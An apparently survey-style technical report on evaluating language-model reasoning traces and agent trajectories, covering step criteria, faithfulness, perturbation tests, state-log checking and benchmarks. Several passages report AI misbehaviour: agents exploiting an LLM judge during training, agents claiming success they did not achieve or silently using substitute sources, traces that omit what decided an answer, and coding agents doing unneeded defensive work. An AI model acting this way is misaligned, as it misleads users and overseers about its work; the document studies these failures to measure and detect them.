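# Evaluating the quality of language-model reasoning: faithfulness, coherence and robustness under perturbation

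## Reasoning traces and what can be measured about them

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a problem and giving its answer. Models solve many hard problems better when they write one, partly because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A problem that needs a long, unpredictable series of steps cannot be solved in a single pass through the network, but the model can write down intermediate results, read them back and continue from there. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its case for evaluating traces on this point.

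A developer may also read a trace to find where a solution went wrong, and a second model may scan it for signs of misbehaviour. Both uses assume that the trace can be trusted to some degree, but it can fail in largely unrelated ways. It may misstate the problem or contain an arithmetic error, and even a trace with no errors may leave out what decided the answer.

An invented problem will serve for most of what follows. A bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 70 rolls in the morning and packs the rest two to a bag. How many bags does it fill? A model writes five lines and answers 13:

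1. The bakery bakes 12 trays with 8 rolls on each.
2. That makes 12 × 8 = 96 rolls.
3. It sells 70 rolls in the morning.
4. That leaves 96 − 70 = 26 rolls.
5. At two rolls to a bag, 26 ÷ 2 = 13 bags.

Evaluators often score a trace one step at a time, where a step is a unit such as a sentence or a paragraph. Real traces are rarely divided clearly into steps. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) lists the usual ways to divide them: splitting at sentence ends, splitting at blank lines, or having another model do the splitting. The choice affects the score. If only step 4 of a five-step trace is wrong, 80% of the steps are correct. If steps 3 to 5 are merged into one paragraph, the score for the same text drops to two out of three, or about 67%.

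### From a single answer to a trajectory

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a file system or a website, and sees the results. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out a pattern that much later work has adopted. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ from the environment and chooses an action aₜ based on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Before acting, it may write a thought. The thought's only effect is to join the context, where later thoughts and actions can draw on it; it does not change the environment or produce an observation. The trajectory is the ordered record of thoughts, actions and observations in one episode.

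Scoring a trajectory is harder than scoring one answer, partly because the facts change along the way. "The drawer is closed" may be true at the third thought and false by the fifth. The agent also rarely sees the whole environment state, which is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes an agent as working from a belief state, its own running picture of surroundings it cannot observe directly. A thought can therefore match every observation so far and still be false, for example because another user has just deleted a file the agent saw earlier.

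Thoughts can also contradict each other when nothing has changed to explain the contradiction. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) gives an example from RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent that runs on GPT-3.5. At iteration 5 it wrote that the fix had worked and all tests had passed, but at iteration 6 it wrote that the bug was still there. An evaluator needs the test log to find out which thought was wrong.

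Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an episode from its outcome. An agent may end the episode by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

A model can reach a correct answer from memory, by a lucky guess, or through two errors that cancel. Nwadike and colleagues also point to contamination, where test questions or close variants of them appear in the training data, so that a problem meant to require reasoning may require only recall.

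How often this happens depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. Of the 237 traces, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. In eight of the 24, the model repaired the error or made it in an approach that did not lead to its conclusion. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven more were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the requested conclusion. Only two traces, about 1% of the correct answers, reached the answer through an argument that failed.

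An answer key would not have exposed the mistake in either of those two cases. One question was how a mute on a violin's bridge alters a model of the instrument, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The language model correctly answered "down", but it argued from the resonance's amplitude, which is a different quantity. The other question was how many eigenvalues of a certain spectrum lie below 14. The language model wrongly assumed that the non-zero eigenvalues come in identical pairs. The two it treated as equal are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was still correct.

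Other studies give much higher figures, up to the 51.8% of correct answers with invalid traces that Lee and Hockenmaier cite for olympiad-level problems in the ProcessBench test set. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports that, when models answered questions from supplied passages, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still ended in the correct answer. This is a percentage of flawed traces rather than of correct answers, so it can't be compared directly with the ProcessBench figure. The GRACE test set also consists of traces on which LLM judges (language models prompted to score another model's text) had disagreed, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary traces.

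Answer keys also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the field's many overlapping terms into four separately defined criteria, though one step can fail several at once. The bakery trace can fail each criterion in turn.

Groundedness is a step's agreement with the question and any documents that come with it. If step 3 were "It sells 60 rolls in the morning", it would be ungrounded, because the problem gives 70. The next two steps would become 96 − 60 = 36 and 36 ÷ 2 = 18. Both are correct arithmetic, and the answer would be 18.

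A valid step follows from earlier steps without logical or arithmetical error. If step 3 is restored but step 4 reads 96 − 70 = 36, the answer is again 18. This subtraction error produces the same wrong answer as the earlier reading error, and the two can be distinguished only by reading the steps. Step 5, "36 ÷ 2 = 18 bags", is now false of the bakery but does follow from step 4, so scoring rules have to settle whether it is a second error or the first one carried forward. Some published definitions of validity require that earlier steps entail the new one, while others require only that the new step not contradict them.

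If step 4 is restored and step 2 is deleted, every remaining line is true and the answer is still 13, but step 4 uses the number 96, which no earlier step supplies. This is a failure of coherence, which requires earlier steps to provide what a later step relies on. Many papers treat coherence as part of validity, but Lee and Hockenmaier separate the two because an incoherent step may still be deducible, as 96 is here from the question. How much a trace may skip is partly subjective. The survey mentions the sentence "A part of something is present in that something", which one team of annotators marked as necessary and another did not. Coherence also requires the parts of a trace to be consistent with each other, so a trace that derives 13 and then gives 15 as the answer is incoherent.

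Utility is how much a step helps to reach the correct answer. A remark after step 3 that seven trays would hold 56 rolls would be true and valid, but it would not help to reach the answer. An evaluator can judge utility against a known solution, or estimate the chance that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from that step. The second method is easy to apply because it needs only an answer key, but it can also give a high score to an unsound step that happens to lead to the correct answer.

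The criteria best fit short, direct solutions. Recent models write long traces that include failed attempts and backtracking. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a wrong step followed by a correction scores badly on validity and utility, even though the correction may be the best step in the trace. The terminology is not yet standard either. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) applies the four criteria but calls the first one "factuality", a term Lee and Hockenmaier avoid because its usual definition leaves out agreement with the question.

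### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

The term "faithfulness" is easy to misread because its meaning varies across this literature. In work on summarization, it means agreement with the input. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) discusses a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article did not give the year, so the detail was factual but unfaithful. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) extends this sense to agents, calling an action unfaithful when it misrepresents or disregards what the agent has observed.

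The other meaning comes from research on explaining models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents the idea as a diagram linking the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). In a faithful trace, the information that determines the answer flows P → C → A, while in an unfaithful one the model can also use a shortcut, P → A, that bypasses the chain of thought.

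Pham and colleagues name the two senses "context faithfulness" and "process faithfulness", and note that either can hold without the other. From here on, this report calls the first sense "groundedness" and uses "faithfulness" only for the second, which is agreement between the trace and what actually produced the model's answer or action. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for a match between a model's thinking and its final answer, which this report treats as coherence.

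A reasoning trace can be true without being faithful. Suppose the bakery question reaches the model with a note attached, "answer key: 13". The model writes the five correct steps, does not mention the note, and answers 13. An experimenter then changes the note to 15 and leaves the five steps unchanged, and the model answers 15. Every line of the trace was true, but the answer changed with the note. The trace is unfaithful because it lacks verbalization, the explicit mention of something that influenced the answer.

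In the second case there is no note. The model writes 96 − 70 = 36 and answers 18. The experimenter replaces 36 with 30 and lets the model finish, and it answers 15. The answer changes with the written figure, which is good evidence that the original trace was a faithful record of a mistaken calculation. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs an LLM judge that a trace with an error can still count as faithful if it shows a flawed but genuine process.

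Probably no judge can apply that instruction by reading alone. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation, so they end up rating plausibility. The argument seems to apply also to an LLM judge that sees only the problem, the trace and the answer. In the first bakery case, a human or LLM judge could at most suspect the note, and an experiment was needed to show what it did.

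Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. A degree of faithfulness can be expressed as a percentage, but the percentage means almost nothing without the procedure used to measure it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares an earlier figure of 39% for the model DeepSeek-R1 with its own figures of 74.8% from one classifier and 94.8% from another. It concludes that the three don't conflict because they measure different things under the same label.

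### Three uses of deliberate alteration

Experimenters alter text for three purposes that are easy to confuse, since the edits can look identical on the page.

A problem perturbation changes the question to test robustness, the degree to which the model still answers and reasons well after the change. If the question is changed so that the bakery sells 72 rolls, the correct answer becomes 12, and a model that still gives 13 may have memorized the original answer. Nwadike and colleagues point to GSM-Symbolic, which replaces a fixed set of school mathematics problems with many controlled variants so that a model can't rely on memorized answers.

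A trace intervention changes the reasoning but not the question, to test whether the answer or action also changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased them and replaced them with filler. The effect varied by task: the trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary and grade-school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) applied the method to agents, giving small Qwen models reasoning written for a history identical to their own except for the state of one lock. The agents acted on this reasoning even where their own history contradicted it.

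The third purpose is to test a metric or an LLM judge, rather than the model that wrote the trace. The experimenter damages a trace in a known way and checks whether the metric or judge detects the damage. This is a form of meta-evaluation, which tests a measuring instrument against trusted labels. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes judges that graded solutions with scrambled steps and correct final answers. One judge solved the problem afresh, confirmed the answer and never examined the order of the steps. Another identified the wrong order but justified it and gave full marks. Yeadon and colleagues observe that inserted flaws may not resemble the errors that models make by themselves, so they collected natural errors.

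What counts as a good result depends on the purpose of the test. If the model solving the problem gets back the trace with 96 − 70 = 36 in step 4, an answer of 18 indicates that it relies on its written steps. An answer of 13 is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the trace or may have noticed the error and recovered, which would be a success in a robustness test. If a judge gets the same trace, all that matters is whether it flags step 4.

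Nwadike and colleagues go as far as sorting claims about reasoning into tiers according to the evidence behind them. At a minimum, an evaluator has to match the evidence to the question:

| Question | Property | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result right? | Answer accuracy; for an agent, outcome | A checked reference answer; the final environment state |
| Does the step agree with the question and documents? | Groundedness | Comparison of the step with that material |
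| Does the thought agree with what the agent had seen? | Groundedness in observations | The observations logged up to that moment |
| Does the thought agree with how things really stood? | Groundedness in the environment state | The state logged at that moment |
| Does the step follow from earlier ones? | Validity | Recalculation, proof checking or expert labels |
| Has the trace supplied what the step uses, and does the answer match the reasoning? | Coherence | A reading of each step, and of the answer, against what precedes it |
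| Does the step help? | Utility | A known solution, or the success rate of continuations from that step |
| Did the written reasoning decide the answer or action? | Faithfulness | Trace interventions |
| Does the trace mention what influenced the answer? | Verbalization | A planted hint that changes the answer, and a search of the trace for it |
| Does performance survive a changed problem? | Robustness | Problem perturbations with known correct answers |
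| Does the metric or judge work? | Accuracy of the instrument | Meta-evaluation on trusted labels, including traces with known damage |

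## Checking an agent's thoughts against the environment state

An agent's thoughts often contain statements about its surroundings, such as "the drawer is closed". When the environment is a program, an evaluator can check these statements against the program's state instead of asking a person or another model to judge them. The evaluator needs a record of the state at the time of each thought and must decide which facts the agent could fairly be expected to know.

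### From a log to a score

Many environments do not keep their past states, so the evaluator should set up logging before the agent runs. For every turn, the log should include the state just before the agent writes, the exact observation it received, the thought, the action, and the state after the action. Descriptions in the thought should be checked against the earlier state, and predictions against the later one. If a script checks everything against the later state, it will count "the drawer is closed" as an error every time the agent goes on to open the drawer.

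Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) take such snapshots in *Agent-Diff*. They built replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar that store their data in database tables, and they copy the tables before and after each of 224 office tasks. They then compare the copies to list the records that the agent added, deleted or changed. The agent fails if it makes any change that the task did not call for, apart from changes to fields such as timestamps. Two snapshots per task are enough for Agent-Diff because it scores outcomes, but checking an agent's thoughts requires a snapshot at every turn.

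The evaluator then splits each thought into claims that can be true or false on their own. "The key is on the table, so I'll take it and the door will open" contains a description, an intention and a prediction. The evaluator leaves out the intention because it has no truth value yet. The evaluator should decide how to handle hedged statements ("the key is probably in the kitchen") and suppositions ("if the key is in the kitchen") before seeing any results. A language model can do the splitting, but it may omit a "not" or a "probably", so it helps to keep the original sentence next to each claim and check a sample by hand.

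The evaluator checks each claim against the log. If the agent writes "The key is on the table" at turn 3, the evaluator checks whether the key's location was equal to "table" before the action at that turn. Words such as "near" need a numerical threshold. Some claims match nothing in the log, and the evaluator should report how many, because if only a third of the claims can be checked, high accuracy on them is weak evidence about the rest.

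Accuracy is the fraction of checkable claims that are true, (1/N) Σ vᵢ, where N is the number of checkable claims and vᵢ is 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. The evaluator can pool all claims, or compute accuracy for each turn and average over turns. A stricter measure is the share of turns, or of whole episodes, that contain no false claims.

### Three possible references

The procedure so far compares claims with the true state, which is the right reference for judging whether a thought would mislead a person who relied on it. However, this is a harsh test of an agent that sees only part of that state. It can also credit a lucky guess, as when an agent that has never looked in the drawer writes "the key is in the drawer" and happens to be right.

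A second reference is what the agent has observed. The evaluator checks whether the latest relevant observation supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open, which isolates errors in reading the observations. A third reference is what follows from the agent's full history of observations and actions, together with the rules it was given. After an agent picks up a key, for example, its thoughts should reflect that it is carrying the key, even if no observation lists what it carries. Both references require assuming something about things out of sight, usually that they stay as they were until there is some sign of change.

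*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for false claims about simulated worlds, makes these choices explicit. A reference world contains the states, the action history and the rules. A view function determines how much of that world the model sees, and a conflict policy determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. In some levels, a notice board contradicts what the agent can see, and the policy gives precedence to the agent's own observations. Without a policy, a claim copied from the board would agree with one observation and contradict another, so the evaluator could not score it.

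### A worked episode

An invented episode shows how far the three references can diverge. An agent has to open a door in a hall. According to its instructions, the brass key fits the door, each turn of the key locks or unlocks it, and the door must be pushed open once unlocked. The agent's observations cover only the room it is in and never list what it is carrying.

1. In the kitchen, the agent sees a brass key on a hook and a steel key on the table. It writes, "The brass key is on the table. Once I take it, I will be carrying it," and takes the brass key.
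2. It sees an empty hook and the steel key on the table. It writes, "I have the brass key. The steel key is on the table," and walks to the hall. As it leaves, a caretaker pockets the steel key.
3. It sees a door that is closed and locked. It writes, "The steel key is on the kitchen table. Turning the brass key will open this door," and turns the key.
4. It sees a closed door, and this time the observation does not mention the lock. It writes, "The door is closed. It is still locked," and turns the key again.

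| Turn | Claim | True state | Observations so far | History and rules | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The brass key is on the table | False | Contradicted | Contradicted | Misread observation |
| 1 | I will be carrying the brass key | True | (prediction) | Follows | |
| 2 | I have the brass key | True | Left open | Follows | |
| 2 | The steel key is on the table | True | Supported | Follows | |
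| 3 | The steel key is on the kitchen table | False | Supported | Follows | Outdated belief, reasonable |
| 3 | Turning the key will open the door | False | (prediction) | Contradicted | Wrong prediction |
| 4 | The door is closed | True | Supported | Follows | |
| 4 | The door is locked | False | Supported | Contradicted | Outdated belief, avoidable |

Six of the eight claims are descriptions, and three of those are true of the state, so accuracy is 50%. The observations support four of the six, contradict one and leave one open. The share supported is 80% (4/5) if the open claim is excluded and 67% (4/6) if it counts as a failure. Four of the six descriptions follow from the history, which is also 67%, but they are not the same four that the observations support. The other two claims are predictions, and one of them matches the next state.

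The two outdated beliefs look the same in the state column but differ in the history column. The agent had no way to know about the caretaker, but it knew that it had turned the key in a locked door, so it should have concluded that the door was now unlocked.

Pooled over all eight claims, accuracy against the true state is 4/8, or 50%. The four turns score 1/2, 2/2, 0/2 and 1/2, which also averages 50%, and only turn 2 is free of errors. If the agent had made four more true claims about the kitchen at turn 2, pooled accuracy would be 8/12, or 67%, but the average over turns would still be 50%. An agent can therefore raise its pooled accuracy by stating obvious facts.

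These figures don't measure how much each error mattered. The misreading at turn 1 did no harm, while the last false belief came just before an action that locked the door again. Testing whether the belief caused that action would require editing the thought and seeing whether the action changes.

### A judge that sees the true state

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, avoided much of the splitting by training agents to write descriptions and predictions in separate marked fields. The agents see images, and their thoughts can contain a description of the current state, some reasoning and a prediction of the next state. The team used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) to train the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with five thought formats. The table gives test success rates on four kinds of task: Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake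 (crossing a grid with holes), navigation in a simulated home, and moving objects with a robot arm.

| What the agent writes before acting | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free-form reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Current state and reasoning | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning and next state | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
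| Current state, reasoning and next state | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a reward for accurate claims | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On all four tasks, agents that both described the current state and made predictions succeeded more often than agents that used free-form reasoning. Agents that did only one of the two had inconsistent results, and those that only described the current state never succeeded with the robot arm. However, an agent can succeed with false descriptions, so these success rates don't measure whether the descriptions are accurate. The paper's overall scores, 0.76 for the combined format and 0.67 for free-form reasoning, are harder to interpret because they also average in an image-similarity score from a drawing task.

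The last row adds a judge. At each turn the environment supplies the true state as text, for example "box0 is above and on the right side of the player". The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, compares the agent's description with the current state and its prediction with the next one, and answers yes or no to each. The reward is

rₜ = 0.5 · match(ŝₜ, sₜ) + 0.5 · match(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁),

where s is the true state, ŝ is the agent's account of it, and match is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A correct description with a wrong prediction earns 0.5. The final row also includes a new method for assigning credit to individual turns, so the judge's reward cannot take all the credit for the improvement. Wang and colleagues do report that this reward alone consistently raised success during training.

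A judge with access to the true state can still be unreliable, because its prompt has to define what counts as a match. The Sokoban prompt requires at least one correct direction between the player, the box and the target. Absolute positions such as "the player is on the left side" don't count, even when they are true. The robot-arm prompt allows coordinates to be off by 10 units. These choices are defensible, but a "yes" from the judge means something different in each environment.

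Other rules are harder to defend. A judge that follows the simplest rule in the FrozenLake prompt must answer yes whenever the player is already at the goal, and the Sokoban prompt tells the judge to accept any prediction once the box is on the target. In both cases the verdict partly measures success at the task, so anyone who used it to test whether accurate predictors succeed more often would find a link that the prompt had helped create. The navigation prompt for predictions tells the judge to assess whether the overall plan is reasonable and to accept "will move left", which describes an action rather than a state.

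Agents learned to exploit the judge. Late in FrozenLake training, they wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" (the gift marks the goal) in very different situations, including one where the goal was still above and to the right. In another case, the agent correctly placed the gift to its left but added a hole on its right, when the state log listed no holes. The judge's prompt counts a correct direction to the goal as a yes, so the invented hole would not change the verdict. An agent that never trained against the judge can't have learned these tricks, but the judge can still make the same mistakes when scoring it.

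To reduce the problem, the team had the language model only convert the agent's text into a structured list of facts, which ordinary code then compared with the true list. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the stated facts that are true and recall R is the share of the true facts that the agent stated. Suppose the true list holds four facts and the agent states three, two of them correctly. Then P = 2/3, R = 2/4 and F1 is about 0.57. In Sokoban, a sentence received a penalty of 0.1 if it was among the agent's most frequent and scored below 0.7.

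F1 suits agents told to describe the whole scene, but it is a poor choice for ordinary thoughts, which mention only what seems relevant. An agent that correctly states one of the four facts scores 0.40, less than the agent above that made a mistake. Precision is fairer for free-form thoughts, with omissions counted separately for the few facts the task depends on.

### Exact comparison of whole states

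An evaluator needs no judge if the agent writes its account in the environment's own notation. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logic language. In one task, the model received a state and the players' moves and had to write the next state as a set of facts. In another, it had to give the state reached after several moves from the opening position. A game simulator supplied the correct sets. The models' answers are generated states rather than thoughts, but they measure the ability to predict states, which VAGEN's agents also need.

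The first score is the Jaccard index, |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y ∪ Y′|, where Y is the correct set of facts and Y′ is the model's set. For the thought with two correct facts out of three stated and four true, it is 2/5, or 0.40. The second score is the share of answers that match the correct set exactly. Averages over the 35 games were as follows:

| Model | Next state: Jaccard | Next state: exact | After five moves: Jaccard | After five moves: exact |
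|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.865 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.977 | 0.836 | 0.843 | 0.591 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.975 | 0.806 | 0.688 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.823 | 0.313 | 0.493 | 0.133 |

Jaccard index and exact match can differ widely. When predicting the next state in chess, Llama 3.3 70B had a Jaccard index of 0.973 but an exact match only 15% of the time. A single move leaves most of a chess position unchanged. If 64 facts describe the board, one per square, an ordinary move changes two of them, and a model that copies the old position scores 62/66, or about 0.94. A Jaccard score should therefore be reported alongside the score for an unchanged copy. Exact match has the opposite weakness, since a prediction with one wrong fact scores the same as one with fifty.

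Exact comparison also penalizes errors in syntax. In the game battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.300 on both measures after five moves, while the weaker Flash model scored 1.000. The two measures can be equal only if every imperfect answer scored zero. Świechowski and colleagues attribute the drop to complex interactions in the game, but they also report that the model recognized all the relevant facts there and repeatedly got the syntax wrong. It seems more likely that the program could not parse the model's answers.

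Models made some errors by following common sense instead of the simulator's rules. The rules of a trading game omitted a constraint that any player would expect, and the models applied it anyway. In two versions of checkers, no rule carried the unused white squares forward, so the correct next state dropped them, but the models often kept them. These answers don't match the simulator's, but they are reasonable by most other standards. Because a logged state reflects any quirks in the program that produced it, an evaluator should read a sample of the apparent errors before attributing them to the model.

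### Benchmarks that score answers and actions

Several benchmarks of agent "hallucination" cover similar ground without scoring thoughts. In HalluWorld, the task pauses at chosen points and the model answers a question about its world. There are 839 questions about games played on a grid, 350 about chess positions and 529 about sessions at a computer terminal. Simulators generate the correct answers for the games and chess. For the terminal, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of the file system, and the benchmark kept only those that GPT-5.4 had also rated fully answerable, so the correct answers for this part are a little less trustworthy. Fixed rules score the model's terminal answers, with no LLM judge.

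The question types correspond roughly to the errors in the key-and-door episode. These are GPT-5.5's error rates with extended reasoning, leaving out questions that combine several skills:

| What the question tests | Grid games | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the current observation | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Remembering earlier states | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
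| Recognizing that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |

This model now almost never misreads its observations, but its main weakness depends on the environment. In the grid games it struggles to predict what fire or flood will do next, and at the terminal it gives definite answers when it should say that it cannot tell. Averaging over the three environments would hide both weaknesses. Error rates also depend on the format of the observation. In the grid games, GPT-4o-mini's error rate was 18.8% when the state was a list of objects and 39.5% when it was a map drawn in text characters.

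Extended reasoning did not help everywhere, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on cause-and-effect questions in the grid games from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. This hypothesis is about the model's thoughts, so its answers alone cannot confirm it. A question can also draw the agent's attention to a fact it would otherwise have ignored, so a correct answer does not show that the agent was already using that fact.

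*MIRAGE-Bench* scores actions and sorts unfaithful ones by whether they conflict with the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observation. In one case, an agent had to send login details to two colleagues. After messaging Mike Chen, it tried to open Mark Johnson's chat, but the attempt failed and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's details to Mike. In the terms used above, its wrong prediction had become a false description of the present.

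Such moments are hard to reproduce in a live environment, so the benchmark's team ran agents until they reached a risky decision, saved everything the agent could see at that point, and gave the same saved context to each model. The model writes one thought and one action. o4-mini then judges whether the response is faithful, incomplete or hallucinated, using the thought mainly to interpret the action. Among models with a complete evaluation, all from 2024 or 2025, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. These rates would be much too high as estimates for ordinary work, because the decisions were chosen from situations where agents tend to fail.

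On 160 samples with human labels, o4-mini agreed with the humans 75.6% of the time, and on hallucinated actions alone it was right 78.9% of the time. In repeated runs with random variation, it matched its original verdicts in 82% to 85% of cases. Researchers can correct for a known error rate, but this judge is so noisy that a three-point gap between two models (such as GPT-4o at 33.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 30.8%) is weak evidence for ranking them.

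Both benchmarks choose the moment to test in advance. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, a different team from HalluWorld's, instead ask where in a finished trajectory things went wrong. Their 693 trajectories average 7.6 steps, where a step includes a thought, an action and its result. They call a trajectory hallucinated if its final answer is wrong, which applies to 443 of them. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right:

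t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* },

where y(τ) is the answer that the trajectory produced, y* is the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory as it would have continued after a correction at step t. Human annotators identified this step by tracing each error back to its origin, with suggestions from language models. They initially agreed on the step 77.9% of the time.

This definition suits debugging better than testing groundedness. A false thought that doesn't change the answer doesn't count as a hallucination, so the misread key at turn 1 would go unrecorded. An algebra error, however, counts as a hallucination even if the agent read every observation correctly.

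Language models struggle to find the step where an error occurred. Given the whole trajectory at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 41.1%, against 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 scored 32.7%, or 42.7% when it received the trajectory one step at a time, which used more than three times as many tokens. The test set is deliberately difficult because it leaves out trajectories on which four judge models, including these two, fully agreed. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate: Gemini 2.5 Pro found 14.6% of them, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in verifying the environment's state from a record of actions and results. If so, a judge with a state log should do better than one with only the transcript, but their experiment did not test a judge with a state log.

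### Reports of success that the trajectory does not support

An agent's final message is often a report to its user, who may read nothing else. Suppose the agent in the hall ends with "I have opened the door," but the log shows that the door is closed and that the second turn of the key locked it.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define this failure with two yes-or-no judgments. The first, φ_exec, is 1 if the trajectory supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second, φ_report, is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that it did. They call the report unfaithful when φ_exec < φ_report, which happens only when φ_exec is 0 and φ_report is 1. An agent counts as faithful if it fails and admits the failure. The definition leaves out agents that complete the task without claiming to, and it makes no assumption about intent.

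Comparing snapshots settles some of these cases. If a report claims that the agent deleted a misfiled document, the list of changed records will show whether the document is gone. It will not show whether the agent read a document, since reading may change nothing. It also cannot detect a substituted source. In one failure that Xu and colleagues describe, an agent cannot open the required file, takes the information from somewhere else and does not mention it. The finished product may look right, so the evaluator has to compare the report with the logged actions as well as the final state.

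To collect examples, the team ran three small open models on tasks they could not complete because their tools were restricted, such as reading a file that would not open, and on similar tasks they could complete. In the impossible tasks φ_exec is 0 by design, so annotators only had to decide what the report claimed. The team collected 3,210 labelled episodes, 940 of them with false reports. Because the team resampled episodes to balance the two classes, the 29% share of false reports is not an estimate of how often these models misreport.

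A simple classifier that reads the models' internal activations detected the false reports better than the strongest LLM judge, by 0.059 in F1 on average. When the classifier signalled a high risk, the system prompted the agent to review its record, which reduced false reports by 40.6% on average. The classifier needs access to a model's internals, which an evaluator of a commercial model usually lacks, but an evaluator who has the log can compare the report with it without that access.

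## Labelling reasoning by hand

A state log can show that a door was locked, but evaluators usually ask people to judge whether the agent's plan made sense or whether a thought took account of the last error message. Human labels also serve as the reference for testing metrics and LLM judges, so labelling mistakes distort every score that depends on them.

### Designing the labels

The evaluator first decides whether to label single steps, whole thoughts, pairs such as a thought and the action that follows it, or entire trajectories. Small units show where an error is, but they take longer to label and may be hard to interpret alone. In the key-and-door episode, an annotator who sees only "It is still locked" cannot judge it. Large units need a rule for mixed cases, such as counting a thought as ungrounded if any claim in it is false.

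Each label should cover one property. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) used five error types to label 225 trajectories of agents that monitor industrial equipment. A factual error contradicts the data, and a referential error cites an earlier result that does not exist. A logical error is a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. A procedural error skips or invents a required step, and a scope error is an action or claim outside the agent's role. Of the trajectories with errors, 48.7% had more than one type, so a form that allowed only one choice would have lost much of the information. A separate yes-or-no question for each type avoids this.

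The five types of error also differ in what the annotator needs to see. An annotator can spot a factual error from one step and the underlying data, but needs the earlier steps to spot referential and logical errors, the prescribed workflow for procedural errors, and a description of each agent's role for scope errors.

Annotators judging whether a thought agreed with the agent's observations should see the record only up to that thought, because later results can make a reasonable belief look careless. Hiding the model's name and whether its answer was correct also helps. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, two experts reviewed each trajectory without seeing each other's decisions or those of the LLM judge.

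An "uncertain" option keeps guesses out of the data. The guide should reserve it for cases the evidence cannot settle, and a separate "not applicable" option should cover thoughts with nothing to judge, such as a bare statement of intent. The evaluator should report how often annotators chose "uncertain". If they chose it for a third of the thoughts and the evaluator dropped those, the remaining figures would describe only the easier cases.

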